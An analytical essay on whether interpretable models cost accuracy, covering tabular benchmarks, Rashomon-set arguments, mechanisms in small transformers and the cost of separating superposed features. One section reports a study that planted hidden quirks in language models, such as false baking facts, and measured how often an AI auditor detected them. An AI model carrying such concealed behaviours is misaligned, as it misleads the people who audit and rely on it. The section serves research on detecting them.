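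Rudin and colleagues show the 1,365 best sparse decision trees for the COMPAS dataset, which records whether criminal defendants went on to reoffend. A court could choose among these trees for fairness or ease of use while losing little accuracy. However, the algorithm that lists them compares each tree with the best sparse tree, so their number doesn't show that sparse trees are as accurate as black-box models.

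Rudin had a similar experience when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could also comment on the logistic regression models, which helped her team find problems in the data and made the predictions more accurate overall. A benchmark with a fixed dataset can't measure this benefit.

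### What broad benchmarks show

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that accuracy and interpretability have no strict trade-off. This claim is fairly weak, because additive models could still be less accurate on average and much less accurate on some datasets.

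*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and 79 classification datasets, where the outcome is yes or no. It scores regression by R², the share of variation that a model explains, and classification by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and its raw scores were not significantly different statistically from those of EBMs. Single decision trees and linear models were in the bottom group. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead, Naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods overlapped too much to rank them reliably.

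All 16 of these methods were interpretable, so the comparison shows which interpretable models are best but not how their accuracy compares with that of black boxes. TabArena, a public leaderboard, includes both. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, all from real applications and with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They score models by AUC for two-class classification, log-loss for more than two classes, and root-mean-square error for regression. The main ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets.

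Codesota copied these June 2026 ratings from the official board, with each model in its best configuration. The last column follows from the Elo formula.

| Model | Elo | How often an EBM should beat it |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained network) | 1673 | 9% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1433 | 28% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1417 | 30% |
| EBM | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | 1171 | 64% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 86% |

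The gap to the leaders may have grown since then. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) tested 13 models on 19 datasets in October, and newer pretrained networks such as LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5 were far ahead of boosted trees. Rankings depend on the datasets and the tuning, though. Logistic regression finished slightly above XGBoost in this benchmark but below it on TabArena.

### How large the gap is

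Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that was slightly better on every dataset would have an enormous lead. TabArena also reports "improvability", which evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. LennartPurucker's *New LBs*, a set of TabArena result files, gives this figure for a slightly earlier leaderboard. The right-hand column below converts it into AUC for a hypothetical dataset where the best model reaches 0.900.

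| Model | Cut in error needed | AUC if the best is 0.900 |
|---|---|---|
| RealTabPFN-2.5 (pretrained network) | 5.0% | 0.895 |
| LightGBM | 11.6% | 0.887 |
| EBM | 15.3% | 0.882 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 31.4% | 0.854 |

On these averages, an EBM has about 4% more error than LightGBM, or half a point of AUC in the example. It closes about 85% of the gap between a linear model and LightGBM. This supports Rudin's point that most of the accuracy Breiman's linear models lose comes from forcing each variable's effect into a straight line and ignoring interactions between pairs of variables.

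EBMs do much worse on some datasets than on others. On the original 2025 leaderboard, an EBM needed to cut its error by a mean of 14.6% and a median of 8.6%, so the 25 datasets above the median must average at least about 21%. XGBoost's results were also skewed, with a mean of 9.4% and a median of 5.6%. An EBM with default settings ranked first among 45 configurations on one of the 51 datasets.

The EBM's disadvantage was also larger in regression. The 2025 files give separate averages for the 38 classification datasets, so the averages for the 13 regression datasets can be worked out from the totals. In classification, an EBM needed a 14.9% cut in error and XGBoost needed 10.7%. In regression, they needed 13.7% and 5.5%, which means the EBM's error was about 9% higher than XGBoost's. The case studies on credit and reoffending are all classification problems, and this alone may make them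 give too favourable an impression of interpretable models.

### Sample size and interactions

In theory, a legibility constraint reduces accuracy more as the amount of data grows. The later TabArena files fit this prediction for boosted trees but not for pretrained networks.

| | 36 small datasets | 15 medium datasets |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, Elo | 1266 | 1332 |
| LightGBM, Elo | 1401 | 1600 |
| Extra error of EBM over LightGBM | 3.6% | 6.4% |
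| Extra error of EBM over RealTabPFN-2.5 | 14% | 9% |

The bottom two rows are estimates from the average improvability figures. The EBM trails LightGBM by nearly twice as much on the medium datasets, but there are only 15 of them, so the 95% interval for the EBM's rating is wide, from about 1200 to 1450. The EBM trails the pretrained network most on small datasets, probably because the network has already learned useful patterns about tables during pretraining, which reduces overfitting without making the model simple. Scarce data used to be the best reason to choose a small, legible model for accuracy alone, but pretraining weakens that reason.

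Boosted trees still perform best on the largest tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. It reports that pretrained networks do well with up to 100,000 training rows, but do worse than tuned traditional methods on larger datasets and on grouped data, such as repeated records from the same patient.

There is less evidence on interactions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites an earlier study in which EBMs lost to another additive model, and attributes the result to a setting that had turned off all pair terms. EBMs usually won when pair terms were allowed. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports that pair terms make additive models substantially more accurate. Interactions among three or more variables seem the most likely explanation for the remaining gap to boosted trees, but this is a guess, because none of these comparisons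 sorted datasets by how much such interactions matter.

### The cost of searching

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that GOSDT took a hundred times as long to find a tree as ordinary methods did, yet its trees were slightly less accurate than ordinary trees limited to a depth of six. This counts against Rudin's suggestion that trees got a poor reputation for prediction because CART didn't optimise them. GOSDT's main advantage in this benchmark was that its trees were easier to read.

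A hundredfold increase matters little if the ordinary algorithm takes a fraction of a second, and the FICO tree took only 8.1 seconds. But the number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of questions, so the search can become impractical on tables with many columns. Recent versions of GOSDT save time by using a black-box model to guide the search, which means the developer has to train a black box as well as the legible model.

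EBMs take longer to train than LightGBM but make predictions faster. In the TabArena files, a full round of tuning took a median of about 2,930 seconds per thousand rows for EBMs and 417 for LightGBM. With default settings, the times were 7.3 and 2.0 seconds. The tuned EBM ensemble then took 0.42 seconds per thousand predictions, and the tuned LightGBM ensemble took 2.64. A lender that trains a model once and uses it for years could therefore save computing time by choosing the EBM.

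### Noisy problems and tiny differences

Critics could object that advocates of interpretable models pick noisy problems, where every method reaches the same maximum accuracy. Rudin largely accepts this, since she limits her claim to noisy problems. But FICO chose its own dataset, so Rudin's team did not pick it to suit their argument.

The TabArena results count against the stronger claim by Rudin and colleagues that black boxes have no performance advantage. Erickson and colleagues excluded data generated by deterministic formulas and kept only real prediction tasks, many of which are presumably noisy, yet EBMs still lost to LightGBM on most of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* adds weak evidence against the noise explanation. It measures how badly a row's nearest neighbour predicts its outcome in each regression dataset, and this error rises with noise. Where the error was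 high, nearly all the methods did worse by about the same amount, and the gaps between them did not shrink. The evidence is weak because the error also rises when data are sparse, and because the comparison included no black boxes.

Critics of benchmarks also have a fair complaint about small gains in accuracy. Rudin recalls papers whose gains were too small to make the new method worth implementing, and suspects that many came from slightly different preprocessing or from repeating experiments until they worked. TabArena's fixed procedure and repeated tests make such errors less likely, but they don't make a small gain useful. Half a point of AUC could be worth a lot to a bank with millions of customers, but a hospital might give it up for a model whose mistakes a doctor can spot, particularly if differences between next year's patients and those in the training data will change the AUC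 by more than half a point.

### Whether a large additive model is still legible

The models in these comparisons are not equally interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classes decision trees as simulatable by a person, but EBMs only as decomposable, meaning that each part makes sense by itself. TabArena has no entries for single sparse trees or scorecards, so the best broad evidence on accuracy is for EBMs, which don't meet the strictest standard, simulatability. A small tree probably loses more accuracy than an EBM, at least in regression, where trees finished in the bottom group and EBMs at the top.

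The 23 variables in the FICO data form 253 possible pairs, and 100 variables would form 4,950. An EBM uses only some of these pairs, but a model with 100 curves and 50 heat maps still has 150 charts. A loan officer could check one decision by listing the largest contributions to the score, but predicting how the model would treat a new kind of applicant would mean consulting all 150 charts. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple", and says that tasks with more than two classes remain hard to interpret even with fairly simple models.

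TabArena's best EBM entry is harder to read than a single EBM because it combines several EBMs with different settings. For regression, an average of additive models is still additive, though it contains every pair of features that any of its members uses. For classification, an average of the models' predicted probabilities is no longer a sum of curves. The entry with a single tuned setting had an Elo rating of 1241, compared with 1280 for the best entry, and even that entry averages models from eight splits of the data. An EBM that someone could print out and read may therefore be a little less accurate than the leaderboard suggests.

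Clear charts can also mislead. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that equally accurate additive models can have very different curves, so a curve describes one model's behaviour and not necessarily the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) gives the example of a model whose chart for race is flat because its training algorithm favours using few variables, while related variables such as zip code have absorbed the racial bias. Someone who checked only the chart for race would conclude that the model was fair.

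## Whether the argument carries over to neural networks

Rudin's case for simple models covers problems with noisy outcomes and leaves out vision and language, where very complex neural networks dominate. But the underlying mathematics isn't limited to tabular data, so its assumptions are worth checking against deep networks one at a time.

### Noise in text and images

Rudin calls a problem noisy when the same input can have different correct outputs. Labelling images is non-noisy, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Next-token prediction is noisy by this definition, because many different words can follow the same opening. Madsen and colleagues' estimate of the loss floor, 1.857 nats, implies that even an ideally trained version of their model would give the tokens that actually come next a geometric mean probability of only about 16%. Rudin's exemption for non-noisy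 problems therefore doesn't cover pretraining language models, though it does cover tasks like identifying which language a sentence is in.

This doesn't make her argument apply to language models, because the argument depends on how an analyst responds to noise. Noise makes models overfit, and the analyst notices and switches to a smaller class of models. Developers of language models see little overfitting, since they usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. In a single pass, the loss on each batch is computed before the model has learned from that batch, so the training loss already measures performance on new data. It gives developers no reason to choose a smaller model, and they have in fact moved to larger ones. If they run out of new text and have to repeat old text many times, overfitting could return and give them this reason to choose simpler models.

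The bound on overfitting from Semenova, Chen and colleagues can't show whether the argument carries over to neural networks. With the variance of 0.19 from the earlier example and c = 10, training on 20 billion tokens would shrink the bound to about 0.001 percentage points. But c grows with the logarithm of the number of near-optimal models, and a network with 1.3 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 21 billion possible settings. If a large share of those were near-optimal, c would be about 14 billion and the bound would be 100 percentage points. The formula is informative for a few hundred decision trees, but it allows almost any amount of overfitting in a large network.

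Noise can also help simple models more directly, by reducing how much the loss rises when they miss some patterns. Suppose a simple model misses a pattern and so treats two possible next words as equally likely. If the pattern determines which word comes next, missing it adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. If the pattern only shifts the odds to 60:40, missing it adds 0.02 nats on average. Text contains both kinds of pattern. For example, the bracket that closes an expression in code is almost certain, so failing to predict it raises the loss nearly as much as missing a fully deterministic pattern. Missing many weak patterns can also raise the loss noticeably.

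Image labels are mostly not random, as Rudin says, and she adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on such problems. Many equally good image networks still exist. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random choices. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the networks averaged 86.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, they averaged 93.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The spread was wider on all three tabular datasets, reaching 1.5 points on one, although smaller test sets probably account for some of that.

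Equally accurate networks can still differ a lot. Two networks that are each wrong on 13.3% of images could disagree on anywhere from none to 26.6% of them. Apicella and colleagues counted the test inputs on which at least two near-best networks gave different answers. Then, for pairs of networks that gave the same answer, they used four standard methods to estimate which parts of the input had mattered most, and measured the overlap. They also varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

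Changing the initial weights often produced fewer near-best networks than other sources of randomness did, but those networks disagreed more. On the tabular datasets, they also generally overlapped least in which inputs mattered. The sources of randomness differed less in this overlap on images. A large Rashomon set is therefore not necessarily varied. This matters for Theorem 9, the packing argument, because its guarantee of simple models depends on how many good models lie far apart, not on the total number of good models.

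These pools are also limited to networks that ordinary training reached, while the theory isn't. A hundred such networks can rely on different pixels and still be equally hard to follow. Apicella and colleagues themselves warn that differences in such estimates don't prove that two networks work by different mechanisms.

### A one-sentence rule that needs a million leaves

Even a large and varied Rashomon set contains a simple model only if good models have simple neighbours. The odd-or-even task showed how this condition can fail for shallow trees. Extending the task to 20 yes-or-no inputs also shows that a model's size can be a poor guide to how hard it is to understand.

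A perfect decision tree must test all 20 inputs on every path, so it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves. If a path skipped an input, changing that input would change the correct answer but not the leaf, so the leaf would be wrong half the time. The additive models that did well on tables fail completely here. When all input combinations are equally common, no single input or pair of inputs is related to the answer, so the models' curves and heat maps would all be flat.

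A neural network needs only 20 hidden neurons of a kind that outputs 1 when its total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

1. Connect every input to every hidden neuron with a weight of 1.
2. Set the thresholds so that neuron k switches on when at least k inputs are "yes". If three inputs are "yes", neurons 1, 2 and 3 are on and the rest are off.
3. Add up the hidden neurons with alternating signs: neuron 1 minus neuron 2 plus neuron 3, and so on. Three active neurons give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0.

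The output is 1 exactly when an odd number of inputs are "yes", a rule that takes one sentence to state. The network has 440 weights and thresholds, compared with more than a million questions in the tree.

So a count of leaves or connections measures how long a model is in one particular notation. The tree is enormous because its notation has no operation for counting. A small size is good evidence of legibility if the reader understands the parts, as with a seven-leaf tree for loans, but someone might still find a short description of what a large model does. The failure of simple models in vision and language is therefore weaker evidence that legible networks would fail too, since a legible network might recognise a chair even if no small tree can.

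Small size isn't enough to make a network interpretable either. Changing each of the 400 input weights at random by up to 2% leaves every threshold switching at the same count, so the outputs don't change. The network has no more connections than before, but a reader now has to work out that the differences between 400 numbers don't matter. Ordinary training leaves networks in something like this state, because tidier weights wouldn't lower the loss.

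Not every task has a short rule. There are 2^1,048,576 different yes-or-no functions of 20 inputs, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 descriptions that are at most a million bits long, so nearly all of these functions need more than a million bits in any notation. Real tasks are far from random functions, but language probably involves both rules that can be short, such as those of grammar, and facts that have to be listed one by one, such as the names of capital cities. A legible language model might therefore have readable rules and still be very large.

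### Crook, Schlüter and Speith's objections

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) criticised Rudin's 2019 version of the Rashomon argument. They found her conclusion attractive but thought her reasons were too weak to support it across all domains.

Their main objection is that Rudin assumes both that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models, when one could as easily assume the opposite. Later work on noise partly answers this by giving a reason to expect many good models on noisy data. Rudin also now makes her claim conditional on simple functions representing complex ones sufficiently well, which makes it easier to defend. But the objection still applies where nobody has checked the conditions, as with most uses of deep networks.

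They also point out that decision trees don't stay explainable if they grow without limit, and the million-leaf tree is an extreme case. Rudin can reply that she counts a model as simple only if it fits on an index card or a piece of paper. That reply deals with the definition problem, but it makes the claim about neighbours harder to satisfy, because an index card holds few leaves.

Finding a simple model also takes time. Crook and colleagues note that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Rudin's best reply is that current algorithms find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be quick to solve on the tables that people actually have. However, she has no such reply for neural networks. Apicella and colleagues say that computing a network's exact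 Rashomon set is generally intractable, so they approximated it by training 100 networks.

The objection most relevant to deep learning is about "hidden patterns", which Crook and colleagues define as complicated combinations of inputs that carry real information. In 2019 Rudin doubted that black boxes could use such patterns where an interpretable model could not. Crook and colleagues respond that for decades, researchers wrote features for images and text by hand or derived them with general-purpose methods, with poor results. Networks that learned their own features then did far better, even in language, which nearly everyone understands intuitively. Crook and colleagues suggest that people often know what would make a good feature but can't express it in terms of pixels or tokens, or would need too many features to write out.

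Rudin largely conceded this in 2025 when she limited her claim to noisy problems, so the two sides now disagree less than they appear to in their papers. The history is strong evidence against small trees or scorecards built directly on pixels and words. It is much weaker evidence against a network that learns its own features under some pressure to keep them readable, because researchers spent few of those decades trying to build one. Crook and colleagues also think the trade-off can be eased, since raising performance lowers explainability for a given amount of development time, but extra time can improve both.

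### Same function, different mechanism

The theorems about Rashomon sets compare models only as functions, meaning by their output for each input. The argument assumes that this is enough. That assumption is natural for tabular data, and it nearly holds for a decision tree, because the tree on the page is also the procedure that produces the answer. But a network's legibility depends on what happens between input and output, and this can differ between two networks with identical outputs. The pattern Rashomon ratio counts models with the same predictions as one, so it would discard the differences that matter for legibility.

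Many of these differences are trivial, such as listing the same neurons in another order. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known candidate for a deeper difference. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but they used 59 numbers instead of 12. In the networks they analysed, training had placed the numbers around several circles, each with its own spacing, and the networks then seemed to use one of two algorithms.

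The clock algorithm adds angles. If a and b sit at angles wa and wb, where w sets the spacing, the network multiplies their coordinates to get the point at angle w(a + b). Its score for each possible answer c is

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On an ordinary clock face, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 9 + 9 all equal 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 3 o'clock, and 9 with 9 gives a point at 9 o'clock. All three are on the line from 3 to 9, and no pair with a different sum lies on that line except at the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint belongs to. Its score is

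pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 therefore have the same midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. Several circles compensate for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network's was still perfect.

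The pizza algorithm avoids multiplication, which is awkward for simple neurons. It needs only absolute values, which a pair of neurons can compute by turning negative totals into zero. This difference seems to affect which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied how far the network could adjust its attention. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with adjustable attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more adjustable attention before they favoured the clock algorithm. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy.

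A less famous result in the same work may matter more for legibility. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study. So most of the networks that learned this very simple task did so in ways nobody had yet explained.

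The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are versions of one procedure rather than distinct methods. The procedure is related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number below 91 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so the networks use a looser version of this method. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that includes the answer, and the overlap between several kinds of group identifies the answer. The paper compares clock and pizza to two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures.

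At that level of description the low-level circuits could still differ, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. In the networks they studied, the total entering a first-layer neuron is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

where φ is a shift that varies from neuron to neuron. Expanding this gives only multiples of cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. The clock needs products such as cos wa · cos wb, and no sum of these terms contains one. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, they found the pizza's disc there too, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks pointed the same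 way.

The two rebuttals come from largely the same team, but the reanalysis of a published network is hard to dismiss. If they are right, clock and pizza are a poor example of equally good networks with different mechanisms. That would be bad news for anyone hoping to choose a legible network from among many, because training would repeatedly produce the same mechanism and sampling more networks would add little choice. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept that the clock remains possible in principle, but training doesn't seem to produce it. Changing the design did make a difference. When a network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The pizza's disc is a flattened version of this shape.

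### Language models matched on behaviour

Modular addition is a tiny task, and researchers judged the mechanisms for it by hand. *The Model Organism Lottery*, the comparison of language models with planted quirks, measured legibility more directly. It used two models of about a billion parameters each and three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. Seven training methods produced 61 models, most of which showed their quirk at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model with the same quirk. For example, the versions of one model with the cake quirk gave false baking facts in 23% to 31% of relevant answers.

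One of the four main tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle was given activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. An AI investigator then tried to identify the quirk from the oracle's answers. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average, but 10.8% of the time for models that had acquired the quirk during a rerun of one of the original training stages instead of in an extra stage added at the end.

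The experimenters then trained 96 more models on the answers of models that already had a quirk, a process called distillation. These students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified it only 16.3% of the time. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse answers and 28.9% when it had learned from example conversations. At least here, the models that were harder to interpret were no better at the behaviour.

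Method seems to have mattered more than chance. When the experimenters retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores barely changed, which suggests that training a model repeatedly and keeping the most legible copy would achieve little. But the cake quirk was hard to detect in nearly every version, so the scores had little room to vary, and the experimenters didn't repeat this test with the other quirks.

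The study measures legibility narrowly, though, by whether a planted habit can be detected, which is much easier than following how a model works out its answers. The experimenters matched how often each quirk appeared, not the models' overall loss, so the results don't give an interpretability tax in nats. The experimenters also suggest that the easier models may have been easy partly because their extra training used unnatural text, which could leave a detectable trace. If so, a high score reflects a conspicuous change to the model more than a clear mechanism.

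One comparison supports this reading. In the main tests, the oracle received the difference between a quirky model's activations and those of the model it came from, and its scores on the Italian food quirk varied greatly between training methods. When the oracle received only the quirky model's own activations, its scores were roughly the same for every method.

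## Why networks mix concepts and what separating them costs

Whether a network with one concept per neuron can match an ordinary network depends partly on why ordinary networks mix concepts. Mixing may let a network fit more concepts into the same number of neurons. Separating them must then require more neurons or reduce capability, and we can calculate the size of this tradeoff in small cases. Mixing may also be an accident of training, in which case a change to the training might remove it without either drawback. There is good evidence that both happen.

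### Two features in one dimension

A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, which we can picture as a point in m-dimensional space. Each feature has a direction in that space, and an active feature moves the point in that direction. At most m directions can be perpendicular to each other. Superposition uses more than m directions, so they cannot all be perpendicular, and an active feature makes several others look slightly active too. This unwanted effect is called interference.

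Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list with a matrix W and then tries to restore it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

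With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. When they were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

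The smallest case shows why sharing works better when features are rare. Suppose features x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is active with probability p, and an active feature is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The compressed layer holds a single number, h. Here are two ways to use it.

1. Give the dimension to x₁. Set h = x₁ and always output zero for x₂. The first output is perfect. The second has an expected squared error of p/3, because the average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3.
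2. Share the dimension. Set h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. With values of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the two errors add up to 1/3. This happens with probability p², which makes the expected error p²/3.

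Separation therefore has 1/p times the error of sharing. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.0167, against 0.0008 for sharing, a factor of 20. Outputting the average value of x₂ instead of zero would improve the first design slightly, lowering its error to p/3 − p²/4. That is still 19 times the error of sharing at p = 0.05, but it is lower than the error of sharing once p exceeds 4/7.

With a second dimension, each feature can have its own and the error is zero. In this example, separating the features therefore means either 20 times the error at the same width or twice the width.

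How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on the readout. Shi, Li and colleagues' survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a version in which each feature is either on or off. With the shared design, a ReLU recovers about 95% of each feature's variance at p = 0.05, and the share approaches 100% as p falls. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A researcher who tested the layer with a linear probe could wrongly conclude that the network had lost half of each feature's variance.

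More features can share more dimensions in the same way. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, it can be recovered perfectly, because its interference on the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. When all three are active with equal values, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features. The interference becomes weaker in higher dimensions. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is close to 1/m when d is much larger than m.

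A neuron can respond to several features even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each lined up with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the layer has lost no information. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of directions, not by the behaviour of neurons. The distinction matters to whether making a network interpretable must reduce its capability, because a lack of space can't explain the mixing that rotation produces.

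### From storing features to computing with them

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have one neuron per feature, which makes it an obvious candidate for an interpretable version of the real one. How much larger would it have to be?

A layer could in principle store a vast number of features, provided that few are active at once, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Computation sets a tighter limit, since a network must be much larger to compute new features from old ones than to store them.

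Theorists usually study the problem with AND, which is true when both inputs are true. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs this way takes 499,500 neurons, each with a single clear meaning.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) describes a network design in which the ANDs of many pairs of inputs are computed using shared neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and is active when at least two of them are on. The AND of A and B is estimated by averaging all the neurons that read both. If A and B are on, all of these neurons are active. If A and another input C are on but B is off, only the few that also read C are active, so the average stays near zero. With m inputs, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m.

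The saving is smaller than it sounds, because the proof uses about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons to keep the error below ε. If the hidden constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, the shared design needs more neurons than the simple one until there are nearly 400,000 inputs. The proof probably uses more neurons than necessary, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe only the limit of very large networks.

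The design also extends to inputs that are themselves in superposition, and to deep networks. Small errors would build up from layer to layer, so extra layers are inserted to clean up the signal. A network of width d can then imitate a circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit with about a million per layer.

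Adler and Shavit (2024) improved on this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They construct a network that computes m′ chosen ANDs without error using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition and only a few inputs active at once. They also prove that any network for this task needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, even if it may make some mistakes.

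The lower bound comes from a counting argument. The same architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, depending on its weights, so the weights must hold enough information to specify the list. A million inputs form about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, and picking one of them takes 39 bits, so a list of a million ANDs takes about 39 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is 2.4 million weights. A square matrix with that many weights has about 1,560 rows, so the layer needs about 1,560 neurons.

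A network without superposition needs one neuron for each AND, which makes a million neurons. In general, it must be m′/n times as wide as a mixed network that computes the same m′ features with n neurons. The table uses the two formulas solved for m′, with base-2 logarithms and every hidden constant set to 1.

| Neurons in the mixed network | Extra width for separation, from the known construction | Most it could be, from the lower bound |
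|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 times | 63 times |
| 10,000 | 30 times | 450 times |
| 100,000 | 170 times | 3,500 times |

The entries are rough estimates because nobody knows the constants, but the growth down each column is more reliable. For this kind of task, the width tax increases almost in proportion to the network's width.

However, width is a misleading measure of the memory and computation needed here. In the separated network for a million ANDs, each neuron has two inputs, so the network has two million non-zero input weights. That is no more than the minimum for the mixed network, although a computer would also have to store which inputs each neuron connects to. If the separated network used an ordinary dense matrix, it would have 10¹² weights, nearly all of them zero, so most of the extra memory and computation for this task would go to storing and multiplying zeros. Whether a legible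 network could avoid this depends on how well hardware handles sparse matrices and whether training can find the right connections.

It is also unclear whether real networks use designs like these. Adler and Shavit mention later work in which ordinary training of toy networks produced one of their techniques. But *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained a small network to compute all the pairwise ANDs of its inputs, reports dense circuits, unlike the scattered connections in Hänni and colleagues' design. Hänni and colleagues also say it is still an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in language models are either on or off, or even sparse.

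### What scaling laws suggest about superposition

If language models rely heavily on superposition, this should affect how their loss falls as they get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this effect in a toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, without interference, and the loss depends on how common the missing features are. Under strong superposition, it represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, where m is the network's width, so the loss does too, for many patterns of feature frequency. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in between, where features already overlap but the network still drops some of them.

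The difference between the two regimes gives another estimate of how much wider a network must be to keep concepts separate. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.1), roughly the pattern that words follow. A network of width m that doesn't mix features represents only the m most common ones, and its loss from the rest is proportional to m^(−0.1). To halve that loss, it has to be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as wide, while a network with strong superposition only has to be twice as wide. If the frequencies fell as i^(−2) instead, doubling the width would halve the loss for both networks. So separating concepts requires much more extra width when many rare features each matter a little than when a few common features account for most occurrences.

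Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, which also matched the 1/m prediction. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea from width to training time. Without superposition, how fast the loss falls during training depends on the statistics of the data, but with superposition the loss follows a common power law across different cases.

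The curve's fit suggests that interference is the cause but doesn't prove it. Shi and colleagues accept an empirical connection but say the mechanism hasn't been established. Larger models differ from smaller ones in depth and training data as well as width, so something other than interference could produce a similar curve.

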